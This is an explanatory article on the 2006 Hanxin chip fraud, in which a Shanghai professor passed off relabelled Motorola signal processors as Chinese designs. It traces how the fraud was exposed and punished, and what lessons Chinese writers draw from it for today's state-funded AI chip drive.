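# The 2006 Hanxin chip fraud as a warning for China's AI chip self-reliance drive

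## What was the Hanxin chip, and why was it believed?

Hanxin (汉芯) was a series of signal-processing chips that Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented from 2003 as Chinese designs. In May 2006 the university dismissed him after a government-organised inquiry found the work fraudulent, as China Daily's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reported. According to press accounts, the first chip came from the American company Motorola, labourers sanded Motorola's name off the casing, and Chen had the Hanxin logo printed in its place.

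The name Hanxin joins *Han*, the word for the Chinese people, to *xin*, which means the core of a chip and sounds like the word for heart. TechTaxi's *Respected professor accused of relabelling Motorola chips as his own invention* (2006) translated it as "Chinese heart" or "Chinese core". Writers still bring up the case when Chinese chip projects fail or their funding comes under investigation. The Young Reporter, a student paper in Hong Kong, retold it alongside the story of an abandoned chip factory, and Swarajya, an Indian magazine, recalled it when China's anti-corruption agency began investigating executives of state chip funds. The state now spends much more on domestic AI chips, which are processors that companies build or adapt to train or run AI models.

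### From a design to a finished chip

A digital signal processor, or DSP, is a chip for fast repeated arithmetic on sound, image or radio signals. A music player, for example, holds a sound as a list of numbers, 44,100 per second for each channel at CD quality. To filter out a hiss, it replaces each number with a weighted sum of that number and the ones just before it:

y(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n−1) + … + h(N−1)·x(n−N+1)

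Here x is the incoming signal, y is the filtered signal, and the h values are fixed weights. With 64 weights, the filter needs about 2.8 million multiplications a second for each channel, and nearly as many additions. An ordinary processor can do this, but a DSP has circuits that multiply and add in a single step, which saves time and battery power. Makers of mobile phones, digital cameras and music players therefore bought DSPs in large numbers.

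Several companies usually work on such a chip before it can be sold. Engineers first describe in code what the chip should do. Software turns this description into a network of logic gates, mostly from a library of ready-made cells, and then into a drawing of every layer of the silicon. In a step called tape-out, the designers send the drawing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints the layers onto silicon wafers, which takes weeks or months. A packaging firm cuts up the wafers, seals each piece in a case with metal contacts and prints a name and part number on top. Finally, a testing company checks whether the chips meet their specification.

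Chen's side could name a Shanghai organisation for every step of making the first Hanxin. In the trade-press article *China follows Godson processors with DSP*, Clarke (2003) reported that university researchers had designed the chip with a cell library from Verisilicon, the foundry SMIC had made it, Global Advanced Packaging Technology had packaged it, and the Shanghai IC Design Research Center had tested it. Clarke considered this all-Chinese supply chain as important as the chip's speed.

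A design team can buy a processor core from another firm, which is legal and common, and then falsely describe the whole chip as its own. A false claim can also be made after the chip is packaged, because the case hides the silicon and the printing on top is easy to change. A demonstration proves that some chip can do the job, but not who designed it. To find that out, an examiner has to open the case, get the foundry's own records, or test the chip and compare the results with products already on sale. Cao (2008), in *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗*, a Chinese-language essay on scientific corruption, argued that the comparison alone would have exposed Hanxin 1 as a Motorola part.

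### Why China wanted a DSP

In the early 2000s, China assembled much of the world's electronics, mostly with foreign chips. SpaceDaily reported that imports made up about 83 percent of the chips sold there in 2004, and TechTaxi estimated that foreign makers supplied about 80 percent of the chips in Chinese-made products in 2005, worth some $36 billion. For DSPs alone, Tech Monitor put imports at more than $1.2 billion a year since 2000, but *Shanghai chips away at high tech industry* (Zou, 2004) reported that Chen expected total use to reach only 1.3 billion yuan ($157 million) by 2005. These figures are so far apart that they are unlikely to cover the same market.

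China's earlier attempts to build a chip industry had gone badly. MIT Technology Review's *China has never had a real chip industry* (2018) describes how Chinese researchers made a transistor not long after the American invention, how the Cultural Revolution then wrecked the young industry, and how the production equipment that Chinese firms imported in the 1980s went out of date before they had learned to use it well. In the 1990s good foreign chips were easy to buy, which weakened the case for making them in China.

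By 2003, Chinese manufacturers were paying licence fees to foreign companies such as Qualcomm, and membership of the World Trade Organization obliged China to respect foreign patents more strictly. Officials could point to these fees as the price of depending on foreign technology. The government responded by pursuing indigenous innovation (自主创新), meaning technology that Chinese organisations design and own. Much of the money for this came through the 863 Plan, a state programme for high-technology research that dates from March 1986, and Chen developed Hanxin as an 863 project.

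A DSP was important to these plans. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Produces its Own DSP* (2003) described DSPs and general-purpose processors as the industry's core technologies. Scientists at the academy had produced a home-grown general-purpose processor in 2002, but China did not yet have its own DSP. Industry officials later recalled in China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006) that the government had been pressing scientists to produce one fast. A university could plausibly have designed it, because design costs far less than manufacturing. In China Daily's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University launches new chips* (2004), a securities analyst called design a safer investment than factories, which need billions of dollars in equipment.

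### Chen Jin's credentials

Chen seemed qualified for the job, and part of his record was real. He took his first degree at Tongji University in Shanghai and moved to the United States in 1991. In 1998 he earned a doctorate in computer engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, while working at the Austin research centre of Motorola, an established DSP maker. His supervisor, Jacob Abraham, told The New York Times (*In a Scientist's Fall, China Feels Robbed of Glory*) that Chen had been a good student with innovative ideas for testing analog circuits. Chen returned to China in 2000, when the country was courting scientists who had trained abroad. He said he Accepted much less than his $80,000 salary to do so. He spent a couple of months at Motorola's design centre in Suzhou, then joined Jiao Tong in May to set up a research centre for chips and systems.

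Chen was a test engineer. Test engineers check whether a finished circuit works as it should, and they can be very good at that without ever having designed a processor. According to Cao, who relied on Chinese press investigations from 2006, Chen hid his lack of design experience with an invented record. He claimed nearly ten years of direct experience in designing and producing chips, a post as a chip design manager at Motorola, and fourteen specialist papers, which the university did not ask to see. Cao thinks anyone with some knowledge of the field could have seen through this, since Chen had joined Motorola only in 1998 and nobody goes from testing to managing design in two years.

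### The launch of February 2003

The Shanghai government's information office hosted the launch at the city's Jinjiang complex on 26 February 2003. Cao gives the fullest account of the event. Leading officials from the Ministry of Information Industry, the city government, and the city's science and education commissions attended. A panel of academicians (members of China's national academies) and leaders of the 863 Plan's chip group certified that Hanxin 1 and its development tools were the first of their kind in China, had reached an advanced international level, and marked a milestone in Chinese chip history. Chen's company, set up two months earlier, announced orders for more than a million chips.

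Its makers described the chip as a 16-bit processor that ran at 200 megahertz and could carry out 200 million instructions a second. A Shanghai foundry could plausibly handle its 0.18-micron manufacturing process. The team had applied for six patents.

Accounts differ on what the guests saw. Cao writes that Chen had built an MP3 demonstration system with the relabelled chips. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* reported that the chip on display was a painted piece of metal. Both may be true if the organisers put out a dummy for the cameras and kept a working board for the experts, but neither account settles whether that happened.

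Much of the outside confirmation relied on information from Chen's own side. Clarke's performance figures came from an analyst at the market research firm iSuppli, who was quoting the university's researchers. A December 2003 press release from ARM, the British designer of processor cores, described the chip as the first Chinese-owned DSP (ARM, 2003). The release announced a licence ARM had just granted to Chen's school, and ARM had no evident reason to check the claim. The figure for orders came from the company itself. The expert panel should have been the real test, but some of its members led the chip work of the programme that was funding Hanxin, so a bad verdict would have reflected on them too. The inquiry later found that Chen had deceived the appraisal teams, among others.

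It probably helped that the technical claims were plausible, since a boast of beating Texas Instruments would have made more people want to test the chip. Clarke called the speed modest for the manufacturing process, and an iSuppli colleague advised the team to stay at the cheap end of the market and avoid competing directly with Texas Instruments. In January 2004, Chen himself told reporters that even his newest chip was two to three years behind those of developed countries.

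### Later versions, money and titles

Chen announced two more chips in January 2004, eleven months after the first, and said another two were coming. The table gives the claims as Zou, China Daily and Cao reported them at the time or later.

| Version | Claimed design | Claimed customers |
|---|---|---|
| Hanxin 1 (February 2003) | 16-bit, 200 megahertz | Over 1 million orders at launch, 1.5 million by January 2004 |
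| Hanxin 2 (January 2004) | 24-bit, 150 megahertz | 2 million orders; the Taiwanese foundry TSMC among the users |
| Hanxin 3 (January 2004) | 32-bit, 300 megahertz, 600 million calculations a second | Interest from SMIC in mass production |
| Hanxin 4 (in development in 2004) | 128-bit | None |
| Hanxin 5 (in development in 2004) | DSP and general-purpose processor on one chip | None |

Some of these claims should have puzzled a careful reader. The company had claimed a million orders for Hanxin 1 in February 2003, yet in January 2004 Zou could report only that SMIC had "expressed an interest" in mass-producing it. The same article said that IBM planned to use the product in future designs, but when TechTaxi searched IBM's Chinese and international websites in 2006, it found no mention of Hanxin. Newspapers were not reading closely either, and Zou's article gave the manufacturing process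 of Hanxin 2 as 0.18 millimetres instead of 0.18 micrometres. Chen's team later presented a fourth version, and IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* reported that they had declared that the chips matched those of the leading multinationals.

Funding followed the announcements, and by 2004 the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's planning body) and the Shanghai government were all supporting Chen's work. The total he received is less clear. Cao puts it at more than 100 million yuan, about $12 million at the 2006 exchange rate, from over forty projects that Chen won after the launch. Zizhu Park's notice *Micro-electronics School of Shanghai Jiaotong University Inagurate* (2003) gives an early and partial figure of 33.45 million yuan in research funds for the school's whole faculty by that September.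 The Young Reporter gives 1.1 billion yuan, about ten times Cao's figure. This may be a translation error, because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, and a translator can easily turn 1.1 of those units into 1.1 billion. No official total is available. The South China Morning Post's *Mainland chip exposed as a fake* noted that the news agency Xinhua gave no sum when the state demanded its money back in 2006.

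Chen gained titles just as quickly. In September 2003 Jiao Tong opened a school of microelectronics with Chen as its dean. A vice-mayor and representatives of about sixty companies, including IBM, ARM and TSMC, attended the ceremony. Yan Xiaolang, who headed the 863 chip programme, co-hosted it and accepted a part-time professorship at the school. The Ministry of Education made Chen a Changjiang Scholar, one of the most prestigious positions open to a young Chinese scientist, and Premier Wen Jiabao toured his laboratory. Chen also joined Shanghai's expert committee on information technology and advised the city on chip design. Soon after the launch, anyone in Shanghai who doubted the chip would have had to raise their doubts with officials who were taking Chen's advice on chips.

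### The present drive for AI chips

The sums are far larger now. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, known as the Big Fund. Its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), nearly as much as the first two together and more than 3,000 times what Cao says Chen obtained. Fortune (2024) reported that the Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake, and that earlier spending on chipmaking had led to corruption scandals and notable failures as well as some successes. The fund is part of a self-reliance drive, in which the state uses funding, procurement and political pressure to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. AI chips looked promising because the field was young. In 2018, the year Huawei announced its Ascend series, MIT Technology Review judged that China was not hopelessly behind in them. Since October 2022 the United States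 has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and has revised the rules several times. A Chinese phone maker in 2003 could order its DSPs from Texas Instruments or Motorola, but Chinese AI companies cannot count on buying the best American chips, so they have a commercial as well as a patriotic reason to want Chinese chips that work.

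## How was the chip faked, and how did the fraud come out?

Most details of the forgery come from Chinese business reporters rather than the government inquiry. The newspaper 21st Century Business Herald ran a series on the case between January and April 2006, and the magazine IT Time Weekly published an investigation in March. Cao's *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗* bases its account of the case entirely on these two publications, so the steps below are what reporters established or insiders told them.

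### The relabelled Motorola chips

In August 2002, six months before the launch, Chen bought ten Motorola signal processors, model DSP56858, through his younger brother in the United States, and they reached him in October. He paid migrant workers to sand the word MOTOROLA off the cases, and the Shanghai branch of Amkor, a packaging company, printed the Hanxin mark on them. Chen used these chips to build the system that played MP3 files. Reports from 2006 often call them Freescale chips, because Motorola spun off its chip business under that name in 2004.

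Cao writes that Chen also used his connections to obtain false certificates for each step of the supply chain, from design at Jiao Tong to testing at the Shanghai IC Design Research Center. The packaging firm on the certificates was Global Advanced Packaging Technology, not Amkor. Chen then used the fake chip to apply for twelve national patents.

Ten chips were enough for a demonstration but not to fill an order. The New York Times speculated that Chen or an associate could have given the foreign chip's specifications to a manufacturer, which would then mass-produce the chip as Hanxin. That would have been much harder than it sounds, because specifications don't include the layout a foundry needs.

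### What the inquiry found about each version

The official findings only partly match the sandpaper story. TechTaxi reported that the university had not confirmed the story, although investigators told local media that the chip used "foreign" technology. The university's statement of 12 May 2006 accused Chen of claiming another company's research as his own but did not name the company, as AFP's *No word on charges for sacked Chinese scientist* (2006) noted.

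The inquiry's finding on Hanxin 1 seems to conflict with the reporters' account. According to AFP, relaying the state news agency Xinhua, the inquiry found that Hanxin 1 was a simple DSP that Chen had developed, and that it could not play MP3 files or verify fingerprints as he had claimed. In the reporters' version, the relabelled Motorola chips did play MP3 files. If both are right, there were probably two chips with the same name, a weak one from Chen's own laboratory and a Motorola part that stood in for it when experts were watching. That would also explain how SMIC, the Shanghai foundry, could appear in the paperwork without having made a Motorola chip. This is an inference from two sets of reports, and it does not establish how much of the weak chip Chen designed himself.

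There is less evidence about Hanxin 2 and Hanxin 3. IT World Canada reported a finding that none of the four versions met the specifications Chen had claimed. The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* said that the chips did not work very well at all. China Daily quoted the university as saying that none of them ranked among the world's leading DSPs. These are much milder charges than forgery, since a chip can miss its specifications and still be a real design. The reports of relabelling concern only the first version.

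Chen's team had presented Hanxin 4 as a dual-core chip, with two processors on one piece of silicon. IT World Canada reported that investigators found only one core, which came from another company. The article mentions Jiao Tong's 2003 licence from ARM but does not say whether the core in Hanxin 4 was ARM's. If the team had a licence for the core, only its claims about the chip were deceptive. Work on Hanxin 5, which the team had begun earlier in 2006, ended with the project.

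Chen relabelled some chips and misdescribed others, yet he also ran a laboratory of more than a hundred researchers. Cao explains this with the "fourth concubine effect", a term he takes from the Chinese writers Liu Huajie and Tian Song. It refers to a character in the film *Raise the Red Lantern* who pretends to be pregnant, expecting this to bring her husband to her every day until she really is pregnant. On this reading, Chen used the fake to win money, and hoped to use the money to hire people who could design a genuine DSP before anyone looked closely. The finding on Hanxin 4 suggests that three years were not enough to design one. Nobody has shown that Chen planned this, however, and Cao also calls the whole project a swindle from beginning to end.

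### The whistleblower

According to Cao, insiders first reported Chen to more than forty national and local government bodies, none of which acted. Cao does not date these reports, and some may be the letters that other accounts place in December 2005.

It is uncertain who wrote those letters. China Daily attributed them to a former colleague or, "by some accounts", to a group of lab assistants, and said that one whistleblower also posted the allegations online. The New York Times referred to colleagues who had a dispute with Chen. These descriptions may fit the same person, since a lab assistant could also be a former colleague. Even if the accusers held a grudge, their allegations could still be true, though they would have needed careful checking.

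The accounts also disagree about when and where the online post appeared. The New York Times put it in December, on a bulletin board that it did not name. Cao dates it to 17 January 2006 and gives its title as 漢芯黑幕, roughly "The dark story behind Hanxin". TechTaxi also describes an anonymous post circulating in January, which makes the January date more likely, although there could have been an earlier message. Later retellings place the post on either Tianya Club, a popular Chinese forum, or a Xinhua board, and the reports from 2006 do not establish which is correct.

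Besides the relabelling, the whistleblowers alleged that Chen ran several companies to profit from his government contracts, including Ensoc, which was registered in Austin, Texas. The official announcements focused on the chips and contained little about the companies.

Jiao Tong defended its dean at once. In what it called a solemn declaration, quoted by Cao, the university said the post seriously distorted the facts, dismissed the talk of fake chips as pure fabrication, and reserved the right to take legal action. Chen said that more than a hundred technical staff had worked hard to develop Hanxin, which may well have been true but did not explain whose chip had played the music.

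The Business Herald published its first article eight days after the post, and as more details came out, the authorities found the matter harder to ignore. According to The Register, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Education and the Shanghai government opened an inquiry in January in response to the December letter. Experts from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had itself financed Hanxin, led the two-month inquiry. By the time it finished, Chinese newspapers had printed long reports of the scandal.

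### The verdict and the penalties

The university published the conclusions on 12 May 2006, nearly four months after it had called the allegations a fabrication. It said Chen had committed serious fraud and deception. According to Cao's summary of the notice, Chen had deceived the appraisal experts, the university, his own research team, the local government, the ministries, the media and the public.

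Chen lost nearly everything that Hanxin had brought him. Jiao Tong removed him as dean, took away his professorship and ended his contract. The Ministry of Education withdrew his Changjiang title and, China Daily reported, the pay that came with it. The China Association for Science and Technology, the national body for scientists' societies, cancelled his award as an outstanding scientific worker. The central government stopped his projects, barred him from state-funded research and ordered him to repay the money. By early 2008 the state had recovered part of it, according to Cao, who does not say how much.

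Reports also conflict on whether Chen confessed. The Dutch trade publication Computable wrote that he had admitted the technology was stolen. The New York Times reached him by telephone two days after his dismissal and reported that he had admitted nothing and would say only that it was not the right moment to talk. The Times account is safer to rely on because the newspaper had spoken to him.

Officials avoided saying whether Chen would be tried. A university spokesman told the South China Morning Post that Jiao Tong would follow the government's decision, and a Shanghai government spokesman told AFP on 15 May that there was no information about a criminal investigation. Almost two years later, Cao wrote that nobody had held Chen legally responsible for defrauding the state, and claimed not to understand why the courts had done nothing about such an obvious fraud. Cao criticized the experts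 who certified the chip at least as harshly, but did not mention a penalty for any of them.

### The checks that failed

The expert panel had the best opportunity to catch the fraud, but a good Motorola chip would have passed any demonstration. It is unclear whether the experts didn't think to examine the chip more closely or preferred not to. According to the university's notice, Chen deceived them, but Cao writes that Chen won over well-known specialists to give false appraisals and that some of them effectively helped him. Cao does not name these specialists or describe what Chen offered them, and there is still much less evidence for this charge than for the relabelling.

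The funding bodies had more chances than the panel to catch the fraud, because Chen won over forty projects after the launch and any funder could have asked for a working sample first. Cao blames the way China awarded large grants. Chinese scientists had a saying that small sums got a big review and big sums got none. Senior academicians often ran major projects and also sat on the committees that judged such projects, where they could favour their own institutions and students. Cao also suspects that fixers steered reviews by choosing who sat on them, but concedes that the inquiry did not mention any. Once the ministries had paid, nobody tracked how the money was spent or audited the results.

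The lack of customers helped protect the fraud. Chen had bought only ten chips, so he would have been exposed if a phone maker had asked for samples, a price and a delivery date for even a few thousand of the 3.5 million supposedly on order. Cao points out that officials could have exposed the fake orders by asking which factory was making the chips and which products would contain them. Because the chip was not on sale, engineers at rival companies also could not buy one and do a teardown, which means taking it apart to see who made it and by what process.

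Jiao Tong could have asked for a chip at any time, but it had a commercial reason not to. TechTaxi reported that the university and Chen had set up a company, Hisys, to develop and market the DSP. The foundry and the packaging firm had records that would have shown what they had really made, but they had no obvious duty to disclose them. Chen announced his result at a press conference rather than in a specialist journal, which would have sent his paper to referees who might have asked for circuit details and measurements.

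Only the people in the laboratory had both access to the chips and the knowledge to recognise a false claim, and the exposure came from among them. Speaking up meant accusing a dean whom the premier had visited, and the university was ready to threaten legal action.

### One man's fraud or a failure of the system

In May 2006 the official statements blamed Chen. The university called his behaviour "despicable" and said that he had breached the trust placed in a scientist and educator. Its list of those he had deceived included his own team and left almost nobody else to blame. The claim about the team is hard to accept in full, because at least some of the engineers on Hanxin 4 must have known that the core came from another company.

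China's independent fraud investigators saw the case as part of wider academic corruption. The best known was Fang Zhouzi, the pen name of a biochemist who ran New Threads, a US-based website that exposed dubious research. According to Cao, Fang's definition of academic corruption included forged careers, plagiarism, invented data and scientists who lent their names to commercial scams. Fang titled an essay on the subject *In the Name of "Science" and "Patriotism"*, a description that also fits Hanxin. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the verdict had vindicated such investigators, and that Chinese researchers found the case all too typical. It also cited a Chinese study in which 60 percent of doctoral candidates admitted to plagiarism or bribery. That is evidence of widespread cheating in universities, but it is not a measure of how many funded laboratories had faked a product.

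On 8 May, four days before the verdict, about 120 Chinese scientists, many of them at American universities, published a letter to the science minister and the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They asked for rules on misconduct and committees to investigate allegations. "The public has the right to know what scientists have done with public funds," they wrote, as quoted by IT World Canada.

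The letter was also meant to protect the accused. *Named and shamed* (Cyranoski, 2006), a report in *Nature*, described scientists' fears that false accusations could lead to persecution like that of the Cultural Revolution. People had turned to the fraud-hunting websites because they did not trust official inquiries, but the websites could publish a charge without investigating it. The Japanese edition of *Named and shamed* (2006) gives two examples. In March, Tsinghua University dismissed a deputy head of its medical school for listing another scientist's paper as his own, which he reportedly blamed on a clerical mistake. In April, Chinese media attacked Sichuan University for clearing a professor whom other researchers had doubted since 2000. The anonymous accusers turned out to be right about Hanxin, and the university's first answer was wrong, but readers in January 2006 could not reliably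 tell.

Other critics blamed the pressure on scientists. The media researcher Bai Ruoyun told The New York Times that well-paid returnees had to produce concrete results in a national competition. Reed Hundt, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, thought the deeper problem was that China had no rule of law for research and development. A Jiao Tong student told the newspaper that Chen was unlucky to be caught and was probably not the worst offender.

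Pressure does not explain everything Chen did, because by Cao's account he had lied about his career to get the job at Jiao Tong, before he had any chip to deliver. It better explains why so few people wanted to test a success that their superiors had asked for. Cao accepts that officials demanded quick and visible results, but largely blames the lack of an independent body to investigate misconduct. He contrasts Hanxin with the case of Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist whose claims about embryonic stem cells were discredited at about the same time. Seoul National University set up a committee soon after the accusations and published its findings eleven days later. The university's president apologised to the public, the South Korean government accepted some of the responsibility, and prosecutors charged Hwang over his use of research money.

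## What warning do Chinese writers draw from Hanxin?

Cao's contrast with South Korea comes from *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗*, the fullest Chinese argument about what the case means. It appeared in February 2008 in *Twenty-First Century*, a Hong Kong journal, when Cao held a research post at the State University of New York. Cao opens by acknowledging that Hanxin may be an isolated case and ends by calling it the tip of an iceberg. The essay doesn't count similar frauds, so it does more to explain how Chen got away with his than to show how many others did the same.

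Two later texts connect the story with the current chip drive. One is The Young Reporter's *No experience, no technology, no talent*, written after November 2020. The other is *20 years ago, he made China's chips lead the world* (2023), an unsigned article that the chip supplier VBsemi posted on its website around the twentieth anniversary of Hanxin's launch.

VBsemi's anniversary article shows how the story has grown. It dates the launch ten days too early and says the expert panel ranked the chip above Intel's. It also says Chen fled to the United States with 1.1 billion yuan during the inquiry. Cao, writing less than two years after the verdict, mentions no escape and says the state had recovered some of the money. VBsemi's article therefore shows what people now take from the case, but it is a poor source for what happened.

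### From the ZTE ban to 2026

The obvious time to recall Hanxin was April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts, software or technology to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. The ban was imposed because ZTE had broken American sanctions on Iran, and it was meant to last seven years. ZTE's production stopped completely. In the end the ban lasted 88 days, according to Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China’s Chip Industry* (2018). Barrett's *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains* (2018) pointed out that ZTE depended on American suppliers as much after the ban as before it.

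Wang and Li (2018) reported in China Youth Daily that computer scientists held an emergency seminar at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing on 18 April, the day after the news broke. The organisers showed a chart of Chinese makers' share of the market for core chips in servers, phones, digital signal processing equipment and other products. The share was zero for more than half of these chips, and the highest was 22 percent, for phone processors. Chen had claimed fifteen years earlier to have opened one of these markets to Chinese suppliers.

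Even so, Wang and Li do not mention Hanxin. The domestic chip people discussed at the seminar was Loongson (龙芯), a general-purpose processor that the institute had begun to develop in 2001. Several speakers said Loongson and similar chips proved that China could design processors, and the problem was that hardly anyone used them. Nobody is reported to have mentioned Hanxin, perhaps because a fake chip does not help explain why real ones go unsold.

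Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, was translating Chinese debates of this kind in a weekly newsletter, ChinAI. One issue from that summer, *The Acquisition of a Chinese AI Chip Startup*, summarized two Chinese articles on the sale of the start-up DeePhi to the American chip company Xilinx. One article concluded that Beijing had been right to allow the sale. The other expected a wave of takeovers among Chinese AI chip firms, because there were too many of them, they were too far from paying customers, and many only adapted foreign designs. Ding commented that the first article underrated DeePhi, and that headlines in both languages treated such sales almost as treason. Ding doesn't mention Hanxin in the summaries or comments, so this issue is not evidence that Chinese writers drew a warning from it.

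The pattern repeated itself after the Wuhan factory project, HSMC, collapsed in 2020. The Young Reporter recalled Hanxin to show that the Chinese chip business had a history of fraud. Most others who wrote about HSMC chose different comparisons or none:

- The Chinese business site 36Kr published a long investigation in January 2021, since deleted, which Boyd, in *Billion Dollar Heist*, translated in slightly shortened form. It includes a history of Chinese chipmaking since the 1980s, without Hanxin.
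- Ng (2021), in *The chips are down for China’s chip industry*, a column for Hong Kong's Apple Daily, blamed twenty years of failure on a system in which businesses need the party's favour. Hanxin falls within those twenty years, but the column leaves it out.
- Kevin Xu, on the blog Interconnected, compared HSMC with Theranos, the American blood-testing company that collapsed in scandal.

In a late 2024 article on AI chips for Tencent's technology news service, Chen Jing, a research director at a computer vision company (not the Chen Jin of the scandal), wrote about Xiangdixian, a troubled start-up that the press had called China's Nvidia. Chen Jing blames the company's strategic mistake of still making desktop graphics cards when demand had moved to data centres. Chen Jing never mentions Hanxin or suggests that anyone faked a chip.

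In 2025, after shares in the AI chip maker Cambricon had more than doubled in a month, Li, Yang and Zhen asked in the state-run Global Times article *寒武纪大涨,中国AI芯片加速国产化* whether Chinese firms could now challenge Nvidia. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* translated a Chinese account of that year's computing boom, in which a manager at a computing-rental firm said it would definitely start projects with domestic chips. None of Ding's headlines for the newsletter between March and early June 2026 names Hanxin, though an issue could mention it without naming it in the headline.

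Chinese writers therefore mention Hanxin only occasionally, and more often in accounts of scandals than in arguments about chip policy. The lessons below come mainly from one scholar and one anonymous retelling, and later writers reached several of them without drawing on Hanxin.

### Does money in a hurry invite fakery?

Cao states this lesson most clearly. China spent 300 billion yuan on research and development in 2006, or 1.42 percent of national output, and officials wanted achievements to match, including a Nobel Prize within twenty years. Leading scientists responded by seeking visible results. Cao thinks this pressure tempted and even encouraged people to cheat, because a success also counted as a service to the nation. Some scientists instead blame the demand for papers in international journals, which Cao calls an excuse.

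The facts partly support this. Chen prepared the fake before most of the grants arrived, so the hope of money may have motivated him. But the Loongson team produced real processors in the same years, under the same national hopes.

The usual remedy is patience, which Li Guojie, a senior computer scientist at the institute, argued for at the 2018 seminar. According to Wang and Li, he said that spending tens of billions would not solve the problem, because chipmaking relies on a long chain of tools, software and production methods that take years to build up. He feared that the state would drop a team if it saw no results after two or three years. In an essay for a Chinese science journal, Li (2018) gave trial and error in real use the same weight as mastering core technology.

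Patience alone would not have stopped Chen, who seemed to be delivering on time. A patient funder might have kept paying him for longer. Li's advice would work against fraud only if funders also regularly inspected a team's work and accepted honest reports of failed prototypes. A team that can admit failure without losing its grant has less reason to pass off someone else's chip as its own.

### Certifying what nobody has tested

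The lesson that best fits the case comes from Cao's criticism of the experts who approved Hanxin, but it needs to be more specific than "test before you certify". If there really were two chips called Hanxin 1, the experts could have thoroughly tested the chip Chen handed over and still approved the wrong one. They needed to pick a sample themselves from the foundry's output.

Background checks would not have been enough either. Song Chunyu, a Lenovo executive who invests in start-ups, told 36Kr that an investor should first ask whether the founder is an industry veteran and whether the goals fit the way the industry works. Boyd's translation presents this as advice for avoiding another HSMC, whose founders had no experience with chips. An investor who asked these questions would more easily catch an ignorant fraudster than a trained one like Chen, who would have passed on paper because he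 had a real doctorate and made modest technical claims.

A working chip can also be less Chinese than its makers claim. Ding (2023), in *Measuring China’s Technological Self-Reliance Drive*, argues that judgments about self-reliance are unreliable because people disagree about what indigenous innovation means and because the "gray zone" between domestic and foreign companies is widening. Hanxin 4 raised the same problem on a small scale because its only core came from another company. An appraiser would have had to decide how much of a chip a Chinese team must design for it to count as Chinese, which can't be determined from a speed test.

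### Publicity and the doubters

According to VBsemi, a few people in 2003 asked whether making chips was so easy, and whether China could overtake Intel in two years when Intel had needed forty. These doubters went quiet as Chen announced one version after another and the media called him a national hero. In 2006, the Christian Science Monitor described Hanxin as part of a much publicised patriotic drive.

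The anniversary article does not name the doubters or quote anything they published. They would also have been disputing a boast about beating Intel that Chen's side does not seem to have made. Patriotic publicity probably made it riskier to doubt Chen, but outsiders also had no chip to examine and might have kept quiet even without the patriotism.

The people who knew something spoke up, but by Cao's account officials ignored them. Institutions that ignored complaints seem to have protected Chen for longer than public enthusiasm did. National pride also didn't stop Chinese business newspapers from pursuing the accusation.

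Cao writes that the two main American funders of research each have an office that deals with misconduct, and that the government publishes case outcomes in its official gazette. In China, Cao writes, the accused scientist's employer usually handles the matter, and either covers it up or makes a show of acting. Jiao Tong's first statement closely fits that description.

### Whether the penalty was too light

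Cao complains that China punishes minor figures for scientific fraud while powerful ones keep their posts and even win promotion. Chen doesn't fit this pattern well, because he was fairly powerful and lost his posts. The complaint that does fit him is that the courts had not punished him.

Later retellings have changed this part of the story in opposite directions. The Young Reporter says that Chen was "found guilty of fraud", which sounds like a conviction and would lead readers to conclude that China punished him properly. VBsemi's version, in which Chen keeps the money, starts a company in America and holds shares in three listed firms, would lead them to conclude that fraud is profitable.

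Neither version shows whether a harsher penalty would have deterred anyone. The HSMC affair came more than a decade later, but it is weak evidence of how Chen's dismissal affected other laboratories, because the people behind it were not scientists and had no professorships to lose.

After the factory failures of 2020, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission criticised local governments for backing companies without experience, technology or talent, and warned that whoever supports a project is responsible for it. None of the Hanxin penalties Cao reports reached the officials who approved the funding. 36Kr found that local governments often preferred to absorb their losses in silence, and the threat of punishment could give officials another reason to hide failed projects.

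### The cost to honest chip teams

VBsemi also draws an opposite lesson. It says the scandal made the state more cautious about paying for chip research, many chip businesses closed, and young engineers left for other industries. In this account, Loongson suffered directly, and the industry stagnated until American sanctions on ZTE and Huawei convinced people that China needed its own chips. On this reading, Chen did the most harm by making it harder for honest teams to get funding and be taken seriously.

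This is plausible, because a fraud that passes every official check gives funders reason to distrust the next team. The Big Fund did not come until eight years after the verdict, so funders may have been cautious in between. But the article identifies no company that closed or budget that shrank because of Hanxin.

Loongson itself survived. *0-1 芯片突破* (Xiao and Zhai, 2022), a Peking University teaching case, describes a team that made hard-won progress over twenty years of work. Loongson's problems in the market would have arisen even without the Hanxin fraud. Explaining the slow sales to Wang and Li in 2018, its head, Hu Weiwu, said that the market would have to drive them and that this might take three to five more years. Chen Jian, who ran a computing company, added that even the Shenwei processor, proven in one of China's leading supercomputers, lacked the software and partner firms that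 buyers expect.

36Kr defends continued spending more broadly, arguing in Boyd's translation that a bubble in chipmaking does not mean the industry is heading in the wrong direction. China's solar panel and electric car industries also went through years of subsidy and fraud, and both now lead the world. The comparison gives a government a reason to keep funding chips after a scandal, but it does not show that chips will follow the same course.

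Honest teams mostly wanted customers. At the 2018 seminar, the engineer Cheng Hua suggested that the state subsidise computers with Chinese chips, as it had subsidised household appliances for villagers. Du Zide of the China Computer Federation objected and preferred tax relief or government purchasing. Such purchases would also have helped against fraud, but only if the buyer needed the chips to work. A commentary on the industry site SEMI China from about the same time warned against relying on the protected market for "self-controllable" chips. It estimated that Chinese makers of general-purpose processors could earn about 40 million yuan a year there, less than the cost of sending one such design to the factory.

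## Does the warning fit today's AI chips?

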